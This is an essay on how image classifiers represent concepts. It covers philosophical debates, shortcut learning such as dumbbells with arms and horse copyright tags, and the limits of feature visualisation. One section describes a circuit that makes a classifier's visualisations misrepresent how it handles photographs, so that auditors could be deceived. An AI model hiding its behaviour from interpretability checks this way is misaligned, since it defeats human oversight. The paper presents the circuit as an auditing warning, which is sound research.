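The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that networks of this kind settle an old argument about general ideas. Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) returns to Locke's general triangle and Berkeley's objection to it. Locke doesn't make clear how the mind gets from triangles with incompatible features to one general idea. In Berkeley's account one triangle stands for the rest, but it is unclear how the mind picks suitable examples.

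Buckner's answer is *transformational abstraction*, in which a network converts its input, layer by layer, into formats that tolerate variation in size, position and angle. Computer-vision researchers call these *nuisance variables*, and they make almost every category harder to recognize. For example, a chair seen from the front looks more like some other things seen from the front than like itself seen from behind. Transformational abstraction can give the two views of the chair similar representations. Neuroscientists have compared the task to flattening sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, where each sheet is a category and the sheets are easy to separate with a line once they are flat.

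The network relies mainly on two operations. In *convolution*, it applies the same small filter at every position, and the filter gives a high number wherever its pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. In *max-pooling*, it keeps only the highest number from each small neighbourhood. If four neighbouring positions give 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the pooled value is 0.9. If the edge moves one position to the right, the four values might become 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0, but the pooled value is still 0.9. The next layer therefore receives only the edge's approximate position. Repeating these operations over many layers, with different patterns, gives the network considerable tolerance to changes in how a thing appears.

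This makes abstraction a matter of degree. For a given range of tasks, one representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require it to ignore. Buckner accepts that everyday categories such as *chair* lack a "perfectly invariant essence", so he does not expect the network to find a single feature that stays the same through every change. He treats a category as a region in a space of representations. He suggests that the closest we could come to seeing such a region might be something like Picasso's *L'Aficionado*, which scatters the themes of bullfighting across the canvas without depicting one coherent scene. If he is right, the jumbled peppers that feature visualisation produces might be less of a failure than they seem, because no single view is the correct picture of a region that covers many views.

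Buckner also claims that networks can produce particular examples from a general category, as Berkeley's account requires. Pooling discards information, so this takes an extra component, such as a generator trained for the purpose. But he also cites evidence that the deeper layers hold *more* accessible information about position, size and angle than the early ones do. Guest and Love likewise found that deeper layers encode even simple features such as orientation better. The deeper layers therefore seem to separate what a thing is from how it appears, while keeping much of the information about both, rather than simply leaving out the details of appearance.

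Buckner aims to explain only one component of intelligence. He sets aside concepts in the more demanding sense, which requires objective standards of correctness that people share. He also discusses adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but which a network labels differently with high confidence. They show that a network's tolerance for variation differs from ours.

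A network can tolerate only the kinds of variation found in its training data and the few, such as small shifts in position, that its design handles. If every training photograph of a dumbbell also shows an arm, the arm's presence is not a nuisance variable, and transformational abstraction would not remove it.

### Can similarity yield a concept?

Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts Buckner's description of the networks but argues that it counts against them as an explanation of concepts. His main argument comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A red triangle resembles a red square in color and a green triangle in shape, so to group things by similarity we must say in which respect they are similar.

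If we ask in what respect red things are alike and answer "in being red", we have used the concept of red, which similarity was supposed to explain. If we answer that they resemble each other in the way that certain earlier things did, we have to say in what respect those were similar, and so on without end. Lopes concludes that similarity presupposes identity, since two things can be alike only in some respect that is the same in both. A network that works with similarities alone would then represent what is *dog-like* but never the kind *dog*.

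The argument is persuasive against a theory in which the mind notices resemblances and builds concepts from them, but less so against a trained classifier. The labels determine which similarities count, because training changes the weights whenever grouping photographs by the wrong similarity leads to a wrong label. The network does not need a concept of red for this, just as natural selection does not need a concept of speed to produce fast antelopes. The network also applies the same function with the same weights to every photograph, so something is identical from case to case.

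This reply stops the regress, but it does not supply a concept in Lopes's sense. For him, concepts are units of thought that can enter into logical relations, such as "every dog is an animal" or "this is the same dog as before". In an example he borrows, a network can learn to recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter very accurately, but it treats them as a category of similar pictures and does not represent Jeter as one man who persists from picture to picture. An ImageNet classifier has the same limitation with Emma the dog. It is trained with one label per photograph, and neither its labels nor its scores can express that a photograph contains two dogs or that one of them was also in the previous photograph.

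As a remedy, Lopes proposes a mind with two systems. One learns similarities from statistics, as a network does. The other is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *language of thought*, an inner system of symbols that combine according to rules. Once the first system comes close enough to a kind, it triggers the corresponding symbol in the second. Lopes admits that theorists could instead keep the networks and drop the demand for exact identity of meaning. His proposal also still leaves the disjunction problem unsolved, because it doesn't explain why a dog-like pattern triggers the symbol for dogs rather than the one for dogs-or-small-wolves.

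### Directions, regions and landmarks

Researchers disagree about what geometric form a concept takes inside a network. The most common assumption is that it is a *direction*, so that moving a representation along it adds more of the concept. Buckner and López-Rubio describe concepts as *regions*. A third proposal is to use a few extreme examples as *landmarks* and locate each representation by how close it is to them.

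In the last layer of a collapsed classifier, a class can be described as a direction, a region or a landmark. The direction for "beagle" runs from the overall average towards the average beagle, the region contains everything nearer to the average beagle than to any other class's average, and the landmark is the average beagle itself. We can follow a direction indefinitely, but a set of landmarks marks out a limited area, in which nothing is more of a beagle than the beagle landmark. Feature visualisation treats a class as a direction, which is how, without a strong image prior, it produced a dog whose ears were five times as floppy as the average dog's.

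After studying DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, Thomas Fel and colleagues suggested in 2025 that it represents each patch of an image as a sum of several blends of landmarks, for example one blend among animals, one among colours and one among textures. A patch might then be mostly rabbit, brown and fluffy. This fits the way this type of network mixes information, but they presented it as a hypothesis to test, and a model trained without labels may differ from a classifier.

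*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, argues that many concepts lie along curves. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car moving in a valley, and the model's representations of the car's position formed a curve. When the researchers moved a representation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the ground. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. The experiment is clear, but position in a toy valley is much simpler than *dog*, and most of the post's other examples come from language models.

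The shape matters for a popular tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will have one simple meaning. Goodfire reports that these features tend to "shatter" a curve into pieces. In one language model, its researchers found a curve that arranged words by how well they rhymed with "-ore". The autoencoder's features for the curve included words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "import" and the sides of triangles, and a person reading that list could not tell that the curve represents rhyme.

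Other results count against a single correct list of features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that large autoencoders trained on the same language model with the same data, but from different random starting points, shared just 30% of their features. The same year, Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that smaller autoencoders miss features that larger ones find, and that the larger ones' features often break down into simpler parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues added that each type of autoencoder has built-in assumptions about the shape of concepts, and can miss concepts of other shapes.

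These autoencoders may still be useful, and the experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Leask were on language models rather than image classifiers. But the experiments make it risky to treat one feature from one autoencoder as the network's concept of a dog. For the same network, an autoencoder with few features might have a single feature for dogs, while one with more might replace it with features for terriers, hounds and wet noses.

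## Why did the dumbbells come with arms?

Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the arms appeared because they were typical of the dumbbell photographs. They may also have appeared because arms help to tell dumbbells from the other classes, or because the image prior supplied them.

Evans's distinction between typical and diagnostic features applies here. If every photograph in the collection showed an arm, arms would be typical of dumbbells but wouldn't help distinguish them from other objects.

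### What an arm is worth as evidence

Suppose that 1 photograph in 1,000 shows a dumbbell, as in a collection of 1,000 equally large classes. Arms appear in 80% of the dumbbell photographs and 5% of the others. The network also has a detector for the shape of a dumbbell, which responds to 99% of the dumbbell photographs and 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and we treat the two cues as independent within each group. A million photographs would then divide up like this:

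| Cues present | Dumbbell photographs | Other photographs | Probability of "dumbbell" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape and arm | 792 | 500 | 61% |
| Shape, no arm | 198 | 9,491 | 2% |
| Arm, no shape | 8 | 49,451 | 0.02% |
| Neither | 2 | 939,560 | 0.0002% |

The same dumbbell shape gets a probability of 61% with an arm and 2% without one. If the classifier ignored arms, every dumbbell shape would get 9%, meaning it was probably a false alarm. Using the arm therefore helps classify these photographs. A class score adds up evidence in logarithms, so an arm raises an image's score by ln(80/5), or about 2.8, and a missing arm lowers it by about 1.6.

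The arm changes the probability so much because the shape detector isn't accurate enough for an object this rare. Suppose a better detector responds to 99.99% of dumbbell photographs and only 1 in 100,000 others. A dumbbell shape then gets a probability of about 95% without an arm and over 99.9% with one. The arm now hardly affects the classifier's answers, but it still adds 2.8 to the score, so a class visualisation might still include it.

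An arm also doesn't help the classifier tell dumbbells from objects that people hold just as often. If 80% of both dumbbell and barbell photographs show an arm, the arm is equally good evidence for either class, and the classifier has to separate them by something else, such as the length of the bar. If arms are in the dumbbell picture because they are distinctive, a picture of the class "barbell" should therefore tend to have arms too.

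If arms instead appeared in only 5% of dumbbell photographs and 0.1% of others, they would be 50 times as common in dumbbell photographs, rather than 16 times. Raising the class score would then favour an arm even more strongly, although most dumbbell photographs wouldn't have one.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if we changed the photographs, the other classes or the prior.

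| Test | If arms are typical of dumbbell photographs | If arms distinguish dumbbells from other classes | If the image prior supplied the arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain with many more dumbbells on racks | Arm fades from the picture | Arm fades | Arm stays |
| Retrain with many more arms in the other classes | Arm stays | Arm fades | Arm stays |
| Keep the network and change the prior | Arm stays | Arm stays | Arm may disappear |
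| Remove the arm from a real photograph | Class score falls | Class score falls | Class score stays about the same |

Covering the arm with a black patch may itself lower the score, because the patch is unlike anything in the training photographs. If the patch follows the arm's outline, the image still contains the arm's shape. A hand also hides part of the handle, so removing it means inventing the hidden part. A cleaner method is to photograph the same dumbbell in the same place, with and without someone holding it.

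We could also show the classifier an arm with no dumbbell to test whether an arm is *sufficient* for the answer "dumbbell", rather than whether it contributes. In the invented example, an arm contributes a great deal, but the classifier gives "dumbbell" only 0.02% when it sees an arm without the dumbbell shape.

If the network were retrained on photographs in which arms were equally common in every class, an arm would no longer be evidence of a dumbbell. But someone would first have to notice the arms, then label or collect photographs accordingly.

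### Testing the dumbbell class for arms

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether the "dumbbell" score depends on arms in real photographs. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors or TCAV, works as follows:

1. Collect example pictures of a concept, here 30 pictures of arms from an image search, and a set of random pictures.

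2. Run both sets through the network and record their representations at one layer.

3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two sets with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the arms, is the concept vector.

4. For each photograph of a dumbbell, calculate whether the "dumbbell" score would rise if its representation moved slightly in that direction.

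5. Report the fraction of dumbbell photographs for which it would rise.

Step 4 computes ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's representation and v is the concept vector. In a layer with two units, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6) give 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so moving towards "arms" would raise the class score. If the dot product is positive for 90 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

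Any set of pictures yields some vector, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5.

They applied the method to two widely used image classifiers and reported that arms mattered more to the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts they tested. They said this result confirmed quantitatively what the 2015 pictures had suggested. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

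The test used real photographs and no image prior, so it counts against the idea that the prior supplied the arms. It does not show whether arms matter because they are typical or because they are distinctive. The TCAV score also does not measure how much the class score would rise, so a cue that raised the class score by a tiny amount in every photograph would still get the maximum of 1.

A concept vector may also capture more than its name suggests. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that these vectors can mix several concepts, depend on where something appears in the image and have different effects in different layers. In Kim and colleagues' own results, for example, the three pictures of stripes most similar to the concept "CEO" were all pinstripes. If many of the 30 pictures of arms came from fitness websites, the "arms" vector may partly represent gyms.

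Even so, the most likely explanation for the 2015 pictures is that arms were reasonably common in the dumbbell photographs and much less common in photographs of other things. One person could help check this in an afternoon by counting how many of ImageNet's dumbbell photographs, of which there are at most 1,300, include arms.

### A reliable cue that the network did not use

Photographs do not fully determine which cues a network uses. Kim and colleagues showed this by writing captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on these pictures, varying how reliable the captions were for each network. In the most reliable set, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly.

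For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, however reliable the captions were. So a cue can be always present and correct and still have little influence. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption, and they used the picture more as the captions became less reliable.

A network may also favour cues that are easy to compute. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracted 10,000 features from one ImageNet classifier and measured how much processing each required. They ranged from simple colour detectors for grass and sky to complex detectors for ears and structured objects. The simple features dominated early in training, and the complex ones tended to have less influence on the network's decisions. A patch of skin colour may be easier to detect than two discs joined by a short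 bar, which would give arms an advantage beyond their value as evidence of a dumbbell.

### Copyright tags on horses

Clever Hans, a horse that could supposedly count, was relying on the facial expressions of the people asking the questions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar case in image recognition.

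Researchers compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of system that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both systems recognised horses very accurately. Heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to each decision highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in that corner.

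Heatmaps alone would be weak evidence. In Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also altered the photographs. Cutting the tag off a horse photograph greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

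About four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, but the tag was still useful for identifying horses because it was distinctive of their photographs. Arms could have been useful for identifying dumbbells in the same way, even if some dumbbell photographs had no arms, so we don't need to guess that the network learned *only* from dumbbells with arms.

The neural network had a shortcut of its own. It needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

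According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its participants noticed the tags for many years. Test accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the test photographs of horses had tags too.

### How common is reliance on context?

Many experiments separate an object from its usual surroundings, or one part of its appearance from another. Kai Xiao and colleagues put objects from ImageNet photographs on different backgrounds. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) cites these studies as evidence that networks are biased towards background and texture.

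Texture, however, is part of the object rather than its context. A network that recognizes an elephant by its skin is using a feature of the animal itself, although people would give more weight to the animal's shape. Background is more like the arms that appeared with the dumbbells.

Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* (2021) surveyed ImageNet classifiers for context features, which it calls spurious features. The study covered 232 classes and, for each, the five units that contributed most to the class score in one network. Five paid workers looked at the photographs that most strongly activated each unit and judged whether it responded to the main object, another object or the background. A majority chose another object or the background for 160 of the 1,160 units, and 93 classes had at least one such unit. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the survey to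 all 1,000 classes and found 630 such units out of 5,000, in 357 classes. For 15 classes, all five units responded mainly to context.

Singla and Feizi also added mild noise to parts of photographs and measured how often a standard classifier was still right. The classifier recognised 95.4% of photographs of drakes (male ducks) without the noise. Noise on a context feature such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a part of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across the whole dataset, noise on context and noise on the object lowered accuracy by similar amounts in the four classifiers they compared. If the classifiers relied mainly on the objects, noise on the objects should have lowered accuracy more.

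Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted a context feature as *harmful* only if it could make the network predict the class without the object. They split each class score into components and used feature visualisation to make a picture of each one. For "hummingbird", one picture showed a bird feeder and no bird. They checked ten components per class by eye and found 322 harmful features in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

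They then searched a collection of nine million photographs for images that contained the feature but not the object. Several classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some classified a photograph of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" was also a class.

The feeder was clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%. But it appeared in no other class, so it was distinctive without being typical, much like the copyright tag. Water jets show a related effect. They appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers mistook many fountains for fireboats.

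From these searches, the researchers built a test set with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, all showing a context feature without the object. They kept only photographs that had misled at least two of four classifiers, so the set is useful for comparing classifiers but does not show how often they fail on ordinary photographs. Since "dumbbell" is one of the classes, some context feature can make classifiers answer "dumbbell" when no dumbbell is there, though it need not be an arm.

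### Do newer systems avoid the problem?

Some newer classifiers depend less on context. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how often a classifier gives a higher class probability to a photograph of the object than to one showing only the context feature. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a large network trained on the usual 1,000 classes, scored 0.803. A version first trained on about 21,000 classes scored 0.910.

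This partly tests whether context features matter because they are distinctive. The larger list includes classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a feeder should no longer be good evidence of a hummingbird. Dependence on context fell, as expected, but did not disappear. The larger list also came with many more photographs, which may explain some of the improvement.

Another approach is to change what the network learns to do. Most classifiers are *discriminative*, meaning they learn the probability of a label given an image. A *generative* classifier learns how probable each image is given a label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that this makes it harder for a classifier to rely only on an easy cue. Once a discriminative classifier can label most photographs confidently from the arm,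 further training does little to make it learn the dumbbell, whereas a generative classifier has to account for both the arm and the dumbbell.

They compared the two kinds of classifier on five benchmarks in which a cue no longer predicts the category or the data come from a different source. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst or, for the tissue slides, on images from a new hospital.

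| Benchmark | Standard discriminative classifier | Generative classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour, with few blond men in training) | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images from other times and regions) | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 53.3% | 61.4% |

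The generative classifiers did better on all five, but the paper's title is too strong. On CelebA, a discriminative method that balanced the classes did almost as well, at 68.9%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier was right about 79.8% of ordinary test comments, compared with 90.6% for the standard one. Li and colleagues also found in a simplified setting that neither kind is always better, and they say generative image classifiers currently take too much computation to be practical.

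Another limit is that a generative classifier can still use the arm. The one in the invented dumbbell example does, and it is a small generative classifier because its probabilities came from Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues expect a generative classifier to give most weight to the features that agree most consistently with the label. That helps if it can recognise the dumbbell's shape more reliably than the arm predicts the label. In their simplified setting, after they made the object's own features less consistent, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one even when the misleading cue failed.

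Models that combine images and language still rely somewhat on context. *SpurLens* (2025), an automatic search for misleading cues, used GPT-4 to suggest 32 possible context features for each of Neuhaus and colleagues' 100 classes. For each model and class, it reports the feature with the largest percentage gap, its measure of reliance. For dumbbells, this was a kettlebell for Qwen2-VL (6.0%), a yoga block for GPT-4o-mini (6.0%), floor tiles for LLaVA 1.6 (8.0%) and a fitness tracker for Llama 3.2 (12.7%).

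None of these is an arm, although people usually wear fitness trackers on their wrists. The smaller gaps may not mean much either, because the largest of 32 noisy measurements will usually be above zero by chance. Some other classes had clearer gaps, such as 22.0% for reeds with tench, a freshwater fish, in Llama 3.2. We can't tell from these results whether the much stronger models released since then share the weakness.

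### In what sense was the arm a mistake?

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes Clever Hans behaviour as the use of "unintended cues" to solve a task. That makes it a mistake relative to somebody's intentions, which the photographs and labels do not record. If arms accompany dumbbells in the training photographs, a classifier that ignores the arms makes worse predictions about similar photographs.

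Suppose a gym uses the classifier from the invented example to take an inventory. One photograph in ten shows a dumbbell, and arms appear in 5% of the photographs whether or not there is a dumbbell. A dumbbell shape without an arm now has a 92% probability of being a dumbbell, but the classifier still gives it 2%. That figure was correct for the training photographs, so the error comes from using the classifier on photographs where arms and dumbbells no longer go together.

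Birkett's claim in The Conversation that a network cannot tell contingency from necessity is too strong if some of the photographs show dumbbells without arms. With the better shape detector, the invented classifier gives a dumbbell without an arm a 95% probability, so it does not treat the arm as necessary. But if every dumbbell photograph includes an arm, the photographs alone cannot show a network or a person whether a dumbbell could lack one.

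Networks can even score higher on benchmarks by relying on context. When Neuhaus and colleagues reduced the influence of harmful context features in one network, its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test fell slightly, from 57.4% to 56.8%. They noted that in classes such as "puck", the cropped test image often doesn't show the object. A classifier can then give the expected answer only by using the ice or the players.

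The standard for what belongs to a dumbbell has to come from outside the photographs, such as from how people use the word. In Singla and Feizi's survey, workers supplied the standard for each object, using a definition and links to Wikipedia. The survey therefore measured how far networks depart from people's idea of an object, rather than finding the object's boundary in the network.

A cue's value depends on whether it keeps working in the situations we care about, not on whether people intended it. Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks develop stand-ins for concepts, which function much like concepts but fail in some circumstances. Some of these stand-ins may track features that remain predictive on new data and that no human has a concept for. A researcher who rejected every unfamiliar cue as a shortcut would miss those features.

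Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish between using context and being misled by it, and point out that people also use context to become more confident about what they are looking at. It is useful if an arm helps a network recognise a blurry dumbbell, but almost anyone would call it a fault if the network answered "dumbbell" when shown only an arm. The 2015 pictures contained dumbbells as well as arms, so they could not show which of these the network had learned to do. A photograph of a bare arm would have been a better test.

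## How far can the pictures be trusted?

A picture of what a network has learned need not reflect how the network handles photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered a classifier so that its visualisations changed completely while its answers about photographs stayed almost the same. Someone who sees an arm in a picture and concludes that the network learned it is therefore assuming that the picture does reflect how the network handles photographs.

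### A circuit that hides a class

Suppose a classifier has a unit for feathers, with activation F, and a unit for doughnuts, with activation D. Geirhos and colleagues added a small detector, E, that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that somebody is optimising. They then combined the three numbers in a new unit:

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large constant. Take k = 100, and an image that gives F = 8 and D = 1. If it is a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero and A = 8, the feather score. If it is an optimised image, E is 0, the second term is zero and A = 1, the doughnut score. Feature visualisation can then raise A only by making the image more like a doughnut, although on photographs the unit responds to feathers and ignores doughnuts.

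Optimised images are easy to detect because they start as noise and never look much like photographs. The detector was right 99.49% of the time. Adding one such circuit for every class made it possible to shuffle the pictures among the classes or make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also found a method that needs no detector. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that are active only at those higher levels. All 512 units in one layer of another network then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

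Nobody has suggested that the 2015 network contained such a circuit. The circuit is a direct warning to auditors, because a company could use one to hide what its model does. But it also proves that a unit can respond differently to photographs and to images produced by optimisation, so we have to check whether this happens in ordinary networks too.

### Ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues made class visualisations for an unaltered network, Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), and compared how strongly the visualisations and real photographs activated the units in each layer. They put the results on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza.

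The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. In these layers, a visualisation of "cat" and a photograph of a cat produced activations no more alike than those produced by photographs of a cat and a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is a little too strong. They used one visualisation method on one network, and their measure compares activity across a whole layer. A picture could activate the few units that matter most for cats, just as photographs do, and still score low on similarity because it didn't activate hundreds of others that respond to sofas and grass. They accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in its low-level features. But the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, so a picture full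 of cats' ears should resemble photographs of cats there. The result is good evidence against assuming that the network processes the picture and the photographs in the same way when it gives both a high score.

### What the highest point leaves open

The same paper also examines when feature visualisation is *guaranteed* to be informative. Suppose we know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If we always guess the midpoint when predicting the activation for a new image, we can't be wrong by more than half the range between lowest and highest.

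Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation from the two images can guarantee an error of less than half the unit's range. For any unit, there is another with the same two images and activations for which the prediction is wrong by at least that much on some input. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest. The result still holds if we know that the network came from ordinary training, or that the unit's function is convex or always increases with its inputs.

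The dumbbell makes a simple example. Let x₁ be how clearly an image shows the discs and x₂ how clearly it shows an arm, each from 0 to 1, and suppose the class score is

a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂,

for some a between 0 and 1. Whatever a is, the highest score is 1, for an image with clear discs and a clear arm, and the lowest is 0, for an image with neither. But a dumbbell on a rack scores a, which could be 0.99 or 0.01. The picture is the same whether the arm hardly matters or matters more than anything else.

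With only one feature, the two extremes would determine the whole line. This is one of the few cases in which the guarantee holds, and a constant function is another. If we know that the activation can change only slowly between similar images, we can sometimes tell whether it is nearer its maximum or its minimum.

A defender of the pictures can reply that this worst-case result shows only that a prediction could fail for some image and some network, not how often predictions fail for the networks people actually train. We can also collect more evidence than the two extremes. In the example, one photograph of a dumbbell without an arm would reveal *a*. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

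### Can people use the pictures to predict anything?

Experiments with people can measure how informative the pictures are in practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in Inception-V1. The participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

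In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with optimised example images and 92% of the time with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. When participants saw only one strongly activating example, accuracy was 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. Seeing one example is closer to how most readers encounter class visualisations, since articles often print only one or a few per class.

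The comparison may favour photographs, because the test images were photographs too and people could match them by general resemblance. Optimised images should be better at isolating the feature a unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, an optimised image might show only the eyes, while photographs nearly always show the rest of the face too.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this by covering part of a photograph with a square patch in one of two places and asking people which version activated the unit more. This is like asking whether covering the arm or the discs would lower the "dumbbell" score more. People who saw optimised images were right about 67% of the time, and people who saw photographs or a mixture did just as well. People who saw no examples were right 60%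 of the time. So the optimised images helped a little, but they didn't have the special advantage that people had claimed for them.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. None was easier to interpret than the old Inception-V1, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. Real photographs helped participants more than optimised images did for every network tested with both.

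The choice had been between the photographs that activated the unit most and least, which made it as easy as possible. When the researchers also tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance.

All three studies tested units inside the network, and nobody knew in advance what those units represented. People would probably do better with a picture made for the "dumbbell" class score. But they already know what dumbbells look like, so their success wouldn't show that they had learned it from the picture.

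### Clearer pictures

Newer methods produce pictures that people recognise much more easily. VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues published in 2025, adjusts an image to resemble photographs of the class in how it activates the network, rather than to make the class score as high as possible. It records how strongly the photographs activate the network's features, then changes the image until its activations have a similar distribution. This discourages repeated patterns, because real photographs rarely repeat a part such as a dog's ear many times.

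The researchers checked whether the pictures of ImageNet classes were recognisable to the classifier itself and to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. These are the results for one classifier, ResNet50:

| Images | Classifier names the intended class | CLIP names the intended class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard optimisation (2017) | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO (2023) | 29.4% | 12.9% |
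| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

The classifier assigned only about a fifth of the standard pictures to the class whose score they were made to raise. Görgün and colleagues think that irrelevant features in those pictures caused the errors.

They also compared pictures of five dog breeds with photographs of those breeds, using the classifier's last representation before the class scores. The standard pictures of all five breeds clustered together, far from the photographs. DeepInversion's pictures fell in the right breeds' clusters, but it was hard to see a dog in them. VITAL's pictures fell near the middle of the right clusters and looked like the right breeds. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures were also easier to name without a hint.

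VITAL's pictures are therefore closer to prototypes than the exaggerated dogs of ordinary class visualisation. But they get some of their realism from the photographs they match, much as Galton's composites did. If most dumbbell photographs include arms, matching them could put an arm in the picture even if the "dumbbell" score hardly depends on arms. Görgün and colleagues correct for this problem mainly in units inside the network, not for classes. A unit that detects beaks may often be active when there is grass in the photograph, so they give less weight to features that don't contribute to the unit's response.

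*Probing the Probes* (2025) gives some reason to trust a more conventional method. Its optimised images for concepts such as "cat" and "horse" agreed with the patterns in the photographs that best matched those concepts, though the method still needed the usual image prior.

### Bears that people cannot see

We can also ask which images the network fails to tell apart from a real one. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call such images *model metamers*. In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. To make a model metamer of a photograph of a bear:

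1. Run the photograph through the network and record all the activations at one layer.

2. Start a new image from random noise.

3. Adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations at that layer.

Each layer computes its numbers only from the layers before it, so all the later layers match too, and the network classifies the new image as a bear.

People sorted metamers of many photographs into 16 categories. Metamers that matched a photograph's activations in an early layer were easy to recognise. Those that matched in a late layer mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance, about 6%. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

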